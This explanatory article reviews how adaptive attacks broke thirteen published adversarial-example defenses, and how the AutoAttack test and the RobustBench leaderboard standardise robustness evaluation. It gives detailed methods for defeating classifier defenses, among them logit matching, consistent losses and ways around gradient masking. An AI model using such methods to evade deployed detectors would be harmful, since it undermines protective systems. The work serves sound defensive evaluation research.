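Thirteen hand-picked defenses are a weaker basis for generalizing than the sample in the 2018 study of ICLR papers, which included every defense that met a fixed rule. The failure of all thirteen does not give a failure rate for published defenses. But the defenses were chosen before they were attacked, and the paper includes every defense on the original list, even some that turned out to fail in similar ways.

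The list also leaves out most defenses based on adversarial training, and a reviewer objected to that. In a reply published by NeurIPS, the researchers said that adversarial training usually doesn't change the procedure a model uses to classify an input, so a standard attack is already suited to it. The thirteen cases therefore provide little evidence about the many methods that were claimed to improve slightly on adversarial training.

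Tramèr and colleagues began each evaluation by reading the paper closely for reasons the defense might be vulnerable. They then read the source code, which often differed from the paper or included steps the paper had not mentioned, and ran small experiments to test their suspicions. To build the attack, they wrote a loss function, chose a method for optimizing it, studied what went wrong and tried again. They describe the failed attempts as well as the successful ones because earlier papers had usually shown only the final attack, so readers could not learn how it was found.

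Before publishing, the researchers wrote to the designers of all thirteen defenses and offered to share code or adversarial examples. Twelve teams confirmed that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

None of these attacks required new techniques, so anyone could have run them with methods already in the literature. One reviewer of the paper by Tramèr and colleagues counted the lack of new techniques as a weakness and asked how many of the thirteen defenses had really needed a tailored attack, since PGD with better settings broke several of them. The researchers replied that new techniques would have given the false impression that defense designers had lacked the tools.

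### What makes an attack strong

The most general design principle the attacks share is to keep the attack simple. Each successful attack was simpler than the adaptive attack in the paper that proposed the defense, if it had one. Tramèr and colleagues started from plain gradient steps on an obvious loss and added a component only when that failed. When a simple attack fails, the attacker can check the few possible reasons. An attack with many parts may fail because of any one of them, or because two of them conflict.

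Turning a Weakness into a Strength shows the difference. This detector rejects a picture if adding random noise changes the model's answer, or if an attack needs too many steps to change it. An adversarial example close to the boundary between two classes should fail the noise test, and one far from the boundary should need too many steps. The designers tried to evade both tests with a loss made of four terms, two of which had no usable derivative. The new attack first made a high-confidence adversarial example $x'$ from the original picture $x$, then searched the straight line between them:

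$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)x.$$

The search moved a point on the line closer to the original if it withstood noise but lay too far from the boundary, and farther from the original if it lay too close to the boundary. Halving the interval each time quickly led to a point that passed both tests. If the search failed to find one, the attack started again from a new $x'$.

An attack should also cover the whole defense, including any preprocessing of the image. Robust Sparse Fourier Transform compresses and reconstructs each image before classifying it. The designers had made adversarial examples for the bare classifier and shown that compression removed their effect. But every step of the compression was differentiable, so an attacker could run an existing attack on the compression and the classifier together. This attack succeeded by changing a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15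 for an undefended model. The designers had claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST with up to 55 pixels changed, although changing 25 pixels is enough to alter the label people give a digit.

Some defenses have many components, but only one or two affect the decision. The defense in "Are Generative Classifiers More Robust?" runs three networks, combines four scores for each class, draws random numbers throughout and then applies a detector. Tramèr and colleagues compared the four scores and found that three hardly differed between classes. PGD on the remaining score reduced accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, before they had addressed the detector.

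They found another problem with that defense by accident, while testing thousands of random changes to each picture. The MNIST model's scores varied so much from run to run that it gave the wrong answer 5% to 10% of the time even on an unaltered test picture. This variation, rather than a lack of resistance to noise, brought its accuracy below 50% in the test. An attacker could submit the same picture until the model made a mistake.

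#### Consistent losses

The choice of loss matters most. A loss may be hard to optimize, as cross-entropy was for defensive distillation, or it may be the wrong thing to optimize. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. Even the highest possible value of an inconsistent loss may not give an adversarial example, so more steps or a better optimizer won't help.

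EMPIR, for example, runs three networks, two of which store their numbers at very low precision, and returns the majority vote. To attack it, Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three sets of class probabilities and ran PGD on the cross-entropy of the average. Suppose two networks give the wrong class a probability of 0.51 and the correct class 0.49, while the third is certain of the correct class. The wrong class wins the vote two to one, so the attack has succeeded. But the average probability of the correct class is 0.66, and the loss is lower than for many pictures on which the attack fails.

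The attackers knew that this loss was inconsistent but tried it because it was the simplest available. The attack reduced accuracy to 1.5% at an epsilon of 0.031, whereas the defense's designers had reported 13.5% at the much larger epsilon of 0.1. An attack with an inconsistent loss can therefore succeed, but its failure is weak evidence for the defense.

A targeted loss is often easier to make consistent than an untargeted one. For example, "cat, accepted by the detector" is easier to write as one function than "any wrong answer that the detector accepts." A multi-targeted attack runs a separate targeted attack for every wrong class and keeps the best result, which means nine attacks per picture on CIFAR-10.

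#### The optimizer and the training attack

Even with a good loss, the attacker needs a suitable optimizer with enough steps, a sensible step size and several starting points. For some defenses, an attack that only queries the model and compares its outputs works better than one that uses gradients, even though the attacker has full access to the weights.

The last principle concerns defenses that include adversarial training. If the attack used in training rarely finds adversarial examples against the defended model, the model never learns to resist them. Many papers claimed that combining their idea with adversarial training worked better than using either alone, but several of the combinations were less robust than adversarial training by itself.

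### Ensemble Diversity: an attack that stopped too soon

An ensemble combines the predictions of several networks, here by averaging them. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, tried to make it harder for one adversarial example to fool all the networks. Their training method rewarded differences in the networks' predictions for the incorrect classes, while still letting them all predict the correct one. For a given image of a dog, the most probable incorrect class might be "ship" in one network and "truck" in another.

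To measure disagreement, they treated each network's probabilities for the wrong classes as a vector, scaled it to unit length, and computed the squared volume that the networks' vectors span. For two networks this is $\sin^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between their vectors. It is 0 when both networks divide probability among the wrong classes in the same proportions, and 1 when no wrong class gets probability from both. They added two rewards to training, one for the logarithm of this quantity and one for keeping the averaged prediction from becoming too certain.

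The diverse ensemble of three small networks kept 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with an epsilon of 0.01, less than a third of the usual limit, while an ordinary ensemble of the same size kept 23.4%. Pang and colleagues ran seven attacks in all, and their method beat the ordinary ensemble under every one.

Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in the method that should interfere with gradients, so they expected ordinary attacks to work. Testing with seven attacks also gave less assurance than it might seem, because three of them, PGD, BIM and MIM, are nearly the same algorithm, and if one fails the others probably will too. BIM is PGD started from the original picture instead of a random point, yet it lowered accuracy slightly more than PGD did, to 46.6%.

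The settings explain much of this. All three attacks took 10 steps of size ε/10, so no pixel could move more than ε in total. But the allowed range for each pixel is 2ε wide, from ε below its original value to ε above. PGD starts each pixel at a random point in that range, and on average half of the pixels start on the wrong side of the original value, too far from the opposite edge to reach it in 10 steps. BIM starts each pixel at its original value, so it can just reach either edge.

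The new evaluation used the designers' own code and trained networks, and changed the attack one setting at a time.

| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original PGD, 10 steps of ε/10 | 48% |
| Step size three times larger | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per picture | 7% |
| B&B attack on the remaining pictures | 5% |
| B&B repeated several times | 0% |

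Tripling the step size alone lowered accuracy by 22 points. Going beyond 250 steps made no further difference, which suggests that PGD had reached its limit from a single starting point. The Brendel & Bethge attack, or B&B, works in the opposite direction from PGD. It starts with a badly distorted picture that the model already misclassifies, then follows the boundary between right and wrong answers toward the original. B&B was not available when Pang and colleagues published, but PGD alone was enough to reduce accuracy to 7%.

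The ordinary ensemble's 23.4% also came from the 10-step attack, so it is probably far too high. The diverse ensemble is at 0%, so it has no advantage over the ordinary one.

### The Odds are Odd: matching a clean image

Five of the thirteen defenses try to detect adversarial examples. One of them, *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019), relies on the idea that adversarial changes are fragile. Adding random noise to an ordinary photograph of a frog should barely change the model's logits. But if the picture shows a dog that an attacker has altered so that the model classifies it as a frog, the noise should partly undo the alteration and raise the logit for "dog".

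Let $y$ be the class that the model predicts and $i$ some other class. The detector computes

$$\bar\Delta_{y,i}(x) = \left[z_y(x)-z_i(x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\left[z_y(x+\delta)-z_i(x+\delta)\right],$$

where $\delta$ is random noise. The first bracket is the lead of the predicted class on the picture as it stands, and the second is its average lead after adding noise. The result is the amount of the lead that noise destroys. After adjusting for how each pair of classes normally behaves, the detector rejects the picture if this loss is too large for any $i$.

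On CIFAR-10, the defense caught 99% of PGD examples and wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of clean pictures. Roth and colleagues stated that even an attacker who knew about the defense could not evade it. They had tested such an attacker by combining PGD with EOT so that the adversarial examples would withstand the defense's random noise, which seems a reasonable adaptation.

Tramèr and colleagues explain why it was not enough. Suppose a clean picture typically has a lead of 10, which noise reduces to 9. PGD pushes the lead as high as it can, perhaps to 40, and if noise brings that down to 15, the detector flags the drop of 25. An attack that looks for the smallest possible change stops just past the boundary, with a lead near zero, where noise easily flips the answer, and the detector flags that too. EOT makes the lead more stable under noise but leaves it abnormally high. The attacker needs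 a picture whose lead is about 10 and drops to about 9, as a clean picture's does.

The easiest way to get one is to copy the logits of a real picture. The attacker chooses a clean image $x_t$ from another class and uses PGD to minimize

$$\|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2.$$

This is called logit matching. If the altered picture has the same logits as a clean one, any test based only on those logits gives both the same result. For the network that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, the original paper claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. Logit matching fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the pictures with one kind of noise and 10% with ten. Tramèr and colleagues then averaged the matching loss over random noise, so that the noisy logits would match too. Detection fell to 0%, below the rate at which the detector rejected clean pictures.

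EOT did help once the attacker applied it to the right loss. The designers' attack had accounted for the defense's randomness but still optimized for the highest possible confidence.

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had already broken the detector independently with nearly the same attack. They matched the average logits of a whole class, with and without noise, instead of copying one picture. When set to reject 5% of clean pictures, the detector caught between 49% and 88% of the examples made with noise-averaged PGD, depending on the amount of noise. It caught at most 2.2% of those made by matching, fewer than the 5% it would have caught by rejecting pictures at random.

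They also tried to repair the detector. A small network trained to recognize logit-matched examples caught 62.7% of them, but only 1.7% once the attacker also took that network into account. Training the detector repeatedly against such an attacker raised the rate only to 2.9%. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples cannot be detected from the logits. That may be too broad, because all of these experiments used a network without adversarial training. It is hard to make an adversarially trained network produce the logits of a different class within the usual perturbation limits, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open how well the detector would work on such a network.

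The same idea works one layer earlier. The CIFAR-10 version of the generative classifier receives features from a standard image network, not raw pixels. When the attacker made those features match the features of a clean picture from another class, everything computed from them also matched, including the detector's score, and the attack succeeded every time.

### Error Correcting Codes: a hidden numerical fault

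Error Correcting Codes also uses an ensemble, but each network answers a different yes-or-no question. Every class has a codeword, a row of zeros and ones. One network might learn to output 1 for frogs, ships and cats and 0 for the other classes, while the next divides the classes differently. The defense compares the row of outputs with all ten codewords and picks the class whose codeword is closest. If an attacker fools one or two networks, the row should still be closest to the correct codeword, as an error-correcting code recovers a message after a few bits have flipped.

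The paper claimed 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 0.031. It also reported nearly 40% at an epsilon of 0.5, which is large enough to turn every picture gray and so limits any model to 10%. The designers plotted accuracy against epsilon and took its rapid fall as evidence that there was no gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues saw the same plot as evidence of gradient masking, because accuracy should have fallen much further.

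The cause was rounding in the code. Each network ended with a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To combine the networks, the program took a logarithm and passed the result to a softmax, and the attack's cross-entropy loss then took another logarithm. On paper such operations partly cancel, since the logarithm of an exponential gives back the original number, but a computer with limited precision does not recover that number. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid of 20 rounds to exactly 1, and the program computes its slope as exactly 0. No gradient gets past that point, even though the networks are as easy to fool as before.

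The new attack removed the sigmoids and the logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with the logit-based loss that Carlini and Wagner introduced in 2016. An attacker can simplify the model while searching for an adversarial image, because the final image only has to fool the original model. The attack reduced accuracy to below 20%.

Three routine improvements brought it below 5%. Tramèr and colleagues targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, ran each of those attacks from five random starting points, and accepted an adversarial example found at any step instead of checking only after the hundredth. Each change usually gains the attack only a few points, so an evaluation that omits them may overstate robustness by about as much as many papers claim to improve it.

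### Asymmetrical Adversarial Training: a careful test with the wrong loss

The most instructive case is a defense that seemed well designed. In *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019) trained one detector for each class. The frog detector, for example, learns to score pictures of frogs high and all other pictures low, including those an attacker has altered to raise the frog score.

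The detectors can work in two ways. In the integrated classifier, an ordinary network chooses a class, and the detector for that class accepts or rejects the picture. The generative classifier has no separate network. It picks the class whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the picture if that score is below a threshold.

Yin and colleagues tested the detectors separately, with up to 2,000 PGD steps on MNIST and 500 on CIFAR-10, then designed attacks on the complete systems. For the integrated classifier, they first tried the merged classifier that Carlini and Wagner had used against detectors in 2017. The search got stuck, with the ordinary network switching between right and wrong answers while the detector scores stayed very low. So they wrote a two-stage loss that first makes the ordinary network misclassify the image and then raises the highest score among the wrong-class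 detectors. The defense is simple, and images altered to raise the detectors' scores looked recognizably like the target class, a property other researchers had seen in robust models. Tramèr and colleagues at first believed that this defense would withstand their attacks.

The problem was in the attack's loss. The integrated classifier uses only the predicted class's detector to decide whether to reject a picture. If the network predicts "cat" while the attack is raising the truck detector's score, the cat detector can still reject the picture, and the attack has wasted part of its allowed perturbation.

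For the generative classifier, the designers maximized the highest detector score among the wrong classes,

$$L(x',y)=\max_{i\neq y} h_i(x'),$$

where $h_i$ is the score from the detector for class $i$. Suppose a frog gets scores of 5 from the frog detector, 1 from cat and 0 from truck, and the threshold is 2. A change that adds 3 to every score raises the loss from 1 to 4, but the frog detector still wins with 8, and the attack has achieved nothing. A change that lowers the frog score to 2 and raises the cat score to 3 gives a loss of only 3, yet the system now accepts the picture as a cat. The failed attack has the higher loss, so the loss is not consistent.

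Yin and colleagues had found this loss more effective than both cross-entropy and the gap between the correct class and the best wrong one. That is plausible, since an attacker has to get past the threshold as well as change the winning class, and a loss based only on the gap doesn't account for the threshold. But all three losses were imperfect, and this one was still not good.

The new attack deals with both requirements in order. For each wrong class $t$, it first raises $h_t$ above the other scores by a small margin $\kappa$, then raises $h_t$ itself:

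$$L(x',t)=\begin{cases} h_t(x')-\max_{i\neq t}h_i(x') & \text{if this is below } \kappa,\\ h_t(x') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This attack lowered the generative classifier's robust accuracy from 55% to 37% at an epsilon of 8/255, with 100 PGD steps for each target and a threshold that rejects 5% of clean pictures. A version for the integrated classifier first makes the ordinary network choose class $t$, then raises only the score of the detector for $t$. It lowered that classifier's robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

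The adversarially trained network that Yin and colleagues used for comparison had an error of 53.1% under 20 steps of PGD, so its robust accuracy was 46.9%. The correction lowers the generative classifier's robust accuracy from 55% to 37%, which makes it clearly worse than that network instead of clearly better. Yin and colleagues also credit their system for every altered picture it rejects, while the ordinary classifier has no option to reject pictures.

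The attack used in training may have contributed to the defense's weakness. Each detector learned to give low scores to altered pictures from other classes, but not to keep giving high scores to altered pictures from its own class. An attacker can exploit this by lowering the correct detector's score. Tramèr and colleagues suggest training every detector on altered versions of every picture.

They think 37% is close to the true figure, although they cannot prove it. Doubling the number of steps and using ten random starts lowered accuracy by only one more point, and neither the defense nor the attack has complicated parts where a mistake could easily be missed.

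### The other nine defenses

The thirteen results do not form a ranking because they use different data, limits and measures. The researchers call the threat models "mostly incomparable" in the reply that NeurIPS published. The l-0 norm in the table is the number of pixels changed.

| Defense | Data and limit | Claim | Flaw in the original test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 13.1% accuracy; 50.0% with adversarial training | Followed gradients that are valid only over tiny distances | 0%; 0.16% |
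| Generative Classifiers | CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | Classifies altered pictures correctly or rejects them | Attacked all components at once | Every attack succeeds |
| Robust Sparse Fourier Transform | MNIST, l-0 | Over 75% accuracy with 55 pixels changed | Attacked the classifier without the compression | Median of 14.8 pixels needed, against 15 with no defense |
| Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy | CIFAR-10, l-infinity 0.031 | 24% accuracy under standard attacks | Used cross-entropy on a model trained with a different loss | Under 0.5% |
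| EMPIR | CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 13.5% accuracy at 0.1 | Only standard attacks, with 40 steps | 1.5% at 0.031 |
| Temporal Dependency | Speech, no fixed limit | Detects altered recordings | Attack failed even with no limit on the change | Every attack succeeds; median change of 46, against 41 with no defense |
| Mixup Inference | CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 57% accuracy with adversarial training | Averaged finished examples instead of gradients | 43.9% |
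| ME-Net | CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 35% accuracy; 50% with adversarial training | Did not average over the random choice of pixels | 15%; 32% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the paper's own limits | Detects altered pictures with two tests | Loss with four terms; nonstandard PGD | 0% and under 1% accuracy, with none detected |

Temporal Dependency is the only one of the thirteen defenses that doesn't deal with images. It transcribes the first part of a recording separately and checks that the text agrees with the beginning of the full transcript. The designers had tried an attack very close to the right one, but it sometimes failed even with no limit on the size of the change. An attack without that limit should always succeed, so Tramèr and colleagues knew there had to be an error. Their attack pushed the full transcript toward a chosen phrase and the partial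 transcript toward the beginning of that phrase. Pushing the partial transcript toward the current full transcript instead would have put the two goals in conflict, since the full transcript keeps changing during the attack. The defense raised the median change needed only from 41 to 46, on a scale with 65,536 levels.

Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy assigns each class a fixed point in the network's feature space, and the model picks the class whose point is nearest. The largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200, which reminded Tramèr and colleagues of defensive distillation. Dividing the logits by a constant, which had worked against distillation, lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. The attack worked when it ignored the logits and moved the features directly toward the point of each wrong class.

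A large gap between the results of two losses revealed the PGD fault in Turning a Weakness into a Strength. At an epsilon of 0.1, the designers' attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with a logit-based loss, while the usual difference is a few points. Their version of PGD did not take the sign of the gradient. When a model is confident, the cross-entropy gradient can be as small as 0.00001, so without the sign function each step barely changes a pixel. The defense used the same code to count how many steps a picture needed, so the omission probably weakened the defense as well as its evaluation.

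### At or below the baseline

A defense can reach a respectable robust accuracy even though its new idea contributes nothing, as three of the thirteen do when combined with adversarial training.

Mixup Inference blends each picture with others before classifying it. Each blend is 60% the original and 40% another image, which shrinks any adversarial change by two-fifths, and the model averages its logits over 15 blends. The designers' adaptive attack made several adversarial examples with an attack that ignored the blending, then averaged them. Tramèr and colleagues instead ran PGD through the blending and averaged the gradients at every step. With 50 steps, accuracy fell from 57% to 43.9%. The same adversarially trained model had 42.5% accuracy without blending. The 1.4-point difference is weak evidence that blending helps, because the new attack took a lot of computation and they ran it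 only once per picture. More runs would probably have lowered accuracy further.

ME-Net deletes a random share of the pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its designers used BPDA for the reconstruction but did not average over the random deletions. Averaging 40 gradients per step lowered accuracy from 35% to 15% without adversarial training and from 50% to 32% with it. The same type of network keeps over 40% accuracy with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net made it less robust. This is probably because the attack used in training had the same weakness as the one used in the evaluation, so it rarely produced examples that could fool the model.

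k-Winners-Take-All did the most harm. In each layer it keeps only the largest outputs, 10% of them in the strongest version, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture alters which outputs survive, so the loss stays roughly constant over a very short distance and then jumps. The designers did this on purpose to make gradients useless. When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss rose and fell erratically, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.

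They needed the general slope of the loss over a wider area rather than at a single point. At each of 100 steps, they compared the loss at 20,000 randomly altered copies of the picture and moved in the direction these comparisons indicated, which took about two million evaluations per picture. The method resembles EOT, even though the defense is not random, because averaging smooths out the jumps in the loss. Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% for the ordinary model and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one, which therefore had almost none of the robustness that adversarial training normally provides.

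### What the results leave open

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether each paper's evaluation supported its claim. They do not claim that the ideas behind the thirteen defenses are worthless, and another version of the same idea might still help. For example, training on images with pixels deleted and reconstructed apparently made ME-Net's network slightly more robust, though much less than the paper reported. When they removed the deletion and reconstruction step and attacked the network alone, they could not get its accuracy below 10%, even though it had not been trained on adversarial examples. An ordinary network would have dropped to about zero.

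The researchers did not try to bring every defense to 0% accuracy. They stopped once it was clear that the original evaluation was inadequate, so the accuracies they report are upper bounds on the defenses' robustness. This matters most where the accuracies are well above zero, as with Mixup Inference, ME-Net and Asymmetrical Adversarial Training. They also barely examined one version of ME-Net, which reconstructs images by a slower method that takes about a second per image. Adversarial training with this method would have needed around ten years of processor time. They ran only their best existing attack on a version without adversarial training, and its accuracy fell to 13%.

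Several attacks shared a technique, such as matching the features of a clean picture, but no single technique would have worked against all thirteen defenses. Logit matching does not address a majority vote among three networks, and tripling PGD's step size would not have fixed the loss that led to a wrong evaluation of Asymmetrical Adversarial Training. Later papers sometimes oversimplify these results. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), for example, describes the thirteen as having fallen to similar adaptive strategies.

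## Can a standard or automatic test replace a tailored attack?

Tailoring an attack to each new defense takes time and skill, and readers of a defense paper can rarely tell whether the defense's designers did it well. Croce and Hein found that even designers who tried to follow published guidelines could get the evaluation badly wrong. They attributed this to the lack of a test that works without tuning, and built AutoAttack, which runs the same four attacks with the same settings on every model. They offered it as the minimum test for any new defense, not as the strongest possible attack.

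### Auto-PGD

Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. In the evaluation of Ensemble Diversity, tripling the step size lowered accuracy by 22 points. Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε, enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other, and at fixed checkpoints it either halves the step size or leaves it unchanged. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

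The attack halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At step 22, for instance, it halves the step size unless at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss. It also halves the step size if it left it unchanged at the previous checkpoint and has not beaten its highest loss since, because it may then be revisiting the same points. After each halving, it continues from the best picture found so far. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous move, which smooths the path.

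The early intervals are long so that the attack can explore the allowed region before settling on one part. They grow with the total number of steps, so the loss rises more slowly at first in a run of 1,000 steps than in a run of 100, but ends higher. With a fixed step size, the loss usually levels off after a few steps however long the attack runs, so the number of PGD steps in a paper is a poor measure of the attack's strength.

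Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 models. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models, but the average gain was small, and changing the loss made a much bigger difference. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the version of PGD that most often did best.

### Vanishing gradients and the DLR loss

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

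$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

With only two classes, the correct class $y$ and a wrong class $w$, this simplifies to $(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x(z_w-z_y)$. The attacker wants to move the input along the gradient of $z_w-z_y$, since that reduces the correct class's lead. But the factor $1-p_y$ shrinks exponentially as that lead grows.

| Lead of the correct class | Factor $1-p_y$ |
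|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.000045 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 |
| 110 | Too small for 32-bit arithmetic |

PGD under an l-infinity limit can work with a small gradient, because the sign function discards its size, but rounding can make the gradient exactly zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, $p_y$ rounds to 1 once the correct logit's lead exceeds about 17, which removes the term that would lower that logit. Once the lead exceeds about 100, the wrong class's probability also rounds to 0, as happened with defensive distillation. The whole gradient is then zero, and PGD stops changing the image.

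Croce and Hein showed that the scale of a model's logits can distort a PGD test of its robustness. They took a CIFAR-10 model that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019, divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss each time. Dividing the logits changes no prediction, so the true robust accuracy was the same in all four runs. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was almost completely ineffective. Dividing the logits was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of robust accuracy.

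An evaluator who rescales logits by hand has to choose the constant. The Difference of Logits Ratio loss, or DLR, makes the choice unnecessary:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i\neq y} z_i \;-\; z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 10 and the next two have 8 and 5. The loss is (8 − 10)/(10 − 5), or −0.4. If a designer multiplies all the logits by 100, the numerator and denominator also grow 100-fold, so the loss is still −0.4. The loss lies between −1 and 0 when the model classifies the input correctly and is positive when it misclassifies it.

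The logit-based loss from Carlini and Wagner's 2016 attacks has the same numerator as DLR but no denominator, so its size still depends on the scale of the logits. On individual models it did up to 21 points worse than DLR and at most 5 points better. Under Auto-PGD, average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with Carlini and Wagner's loss and 48.53% with DLR.

AutoAttack uses a targeted version of DLR, which it runs against each of the nine wrong classes that the model rates highest:

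$$\frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)}.$$

The denominator has to change because the target $t$ may be the class in third place. With the old denominator, the loss would then be −1 whatever the logits were, so its gradient would be zero. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set of pictures in 100 classes) and ImageNet, the targeted version was stronger on 35 of 36 models, in one case by more than 12 points. AutoAttack also keeps an untargeted Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, partly because that loss works best against randomized defenses.

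### FAB, Square Attack and counting the worst case

The third attack, FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), searches for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, whereas Auto-PGD searches for the highest loss within the limit. FAB treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat near the current picture, and uses the gradients of the logits to move toward it. The attack succeeds if the smallest change it finds is within epsilon.

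The fourth attack uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not affect it. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, in *Square Attack*, designed a random search that alters one square patch of the picture at a time. The attack picks a position at random, changes the pixels there by about as much as the limit allows, and keeps the change if the model's output moves toward a wrong classification. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries per picture and allows each gradient attack 100 steps per run.

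AutoAttack counts a picture as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it, because an attacker can use a different method for each picture. Suppose attack A fails on pictures 1 to 5 of ten and attack B fails on pictures 4 to 8. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, and so does the average of the two. But both attacks fail only on pictures 4 and 5, so the robust accuracy is at most 20%.

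The later attacks run only on pictures that the earlier ones failed to break, which saves computation without changing the count.

### What AutoAttack found

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all but one model, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which came from an attack that used far more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps.

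No single attack was reliable on every model. The first four rows below are for CIFAR-10 models with an epsilon of about 8/255, and the last is for an MNIST model with an epsilon of 0.3. All figures are robust accuracy in percent.

| Model | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang (2020) | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
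| k-Winners-Take-All, adversarially trained | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Chan (2020) | 15.5 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| Wang and Zhang (2019) | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| Mądry, MNIST | 89.62 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |

The model in the first row has a clean accuracy of 93.52%, so the cross-entropy attack found adversarial examples for only about 4% of the pictures. The targeted DLR attack found one for every picture. Anyone who tested the model only with the cross-entropy attack, even with a well-chosen step size, would have thought it was the most robust CIFAR-10 model.

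FAB found no adversarial examples against k-Winners-Take-All, where Square Attack was the strongest of the four. The targeted DLR attack was the most dependable. It never left accuracy more than 12 points above what the best attack left, while the largest gap was 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for the cross-entropy attack. Worst-case counting, which credits a model with an input only if it withstands all four attacks, can give a lower accuracy than any single attack. On the Wang and Zhang model, the two strongest attacks left 29.10% and 29.73%, but the four together left 26.93%.

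The largest corrections were to models that relied on a new idea. Most variants of adversarial training lost between 0 and 6 points, which is still enough to change their ranking.

AutoAttack needs changes for randomized defenses. Auto-PGD averages 20 gradients at each step, as in EOT, and Square Attack accepts a change only if it helps on average over 20 runs of the model. Croce and Hein left out FAB because it returns images right at the decision boundary, where a little randomness can restore the correct answer. This version measured lower accuracy than published for all nine randomized models, by more than 10 points for seven and more than 25 for three.

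Two of the nine were versions of ME-Net, one of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues attacked by hand. With adversarial training, ME-Net kept 26.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and 32% under the tailored attack. Without adversarial training, it kept 18.2% under AutoAttack and 15% under the tailored attack. The two teams may not have attacked identical networks, but here the standard test did about as well as the experts' attack.

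k-Winners-Take-All is a counterexample. AutoAttack showed that the published 52.4% was wrong, but its own 18.50% was also far too high, since the tailored attack by Tramèr and colleagues left 0.16%.

### RobustBench

A fixed test also lets researchers compare models from different papers. The RobustBench leaderboard, which Croce and colleagues set up in 2020, ranks models by running AutoAttack on all of them. Its maintainers run the test on the submitted weights. They may temporarily list a model without its weights, but they mark the result as unverified.

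To keep the results reliable, Croce and colleagues accept only certain kinds of model on their leaderboard. A model's gradients with respect to the picture must generally be nonzero, the model must always give the same output for the same picture, and it must not run an optimization loop to produce that output. These rules exclude thermometer encoding, random resizing and Defense-GAN, for example. Croce and colleagues argue that such defenses mostly make attacks harder to run without adding much robustness. They acknowledge that the rules may bias the leaderboard, and say they will relax them if someone finds a standard test that works for the excluded kinds.

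k-Winners-Take-All satisfies all three rules, and it led to a further safeguard. Square Attack had done more than 10 points better on it than the gradient attacks, which is one of the five warning signs of masking. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient attacks achieved, and the leaderboard marks such results as potentially unreliable.

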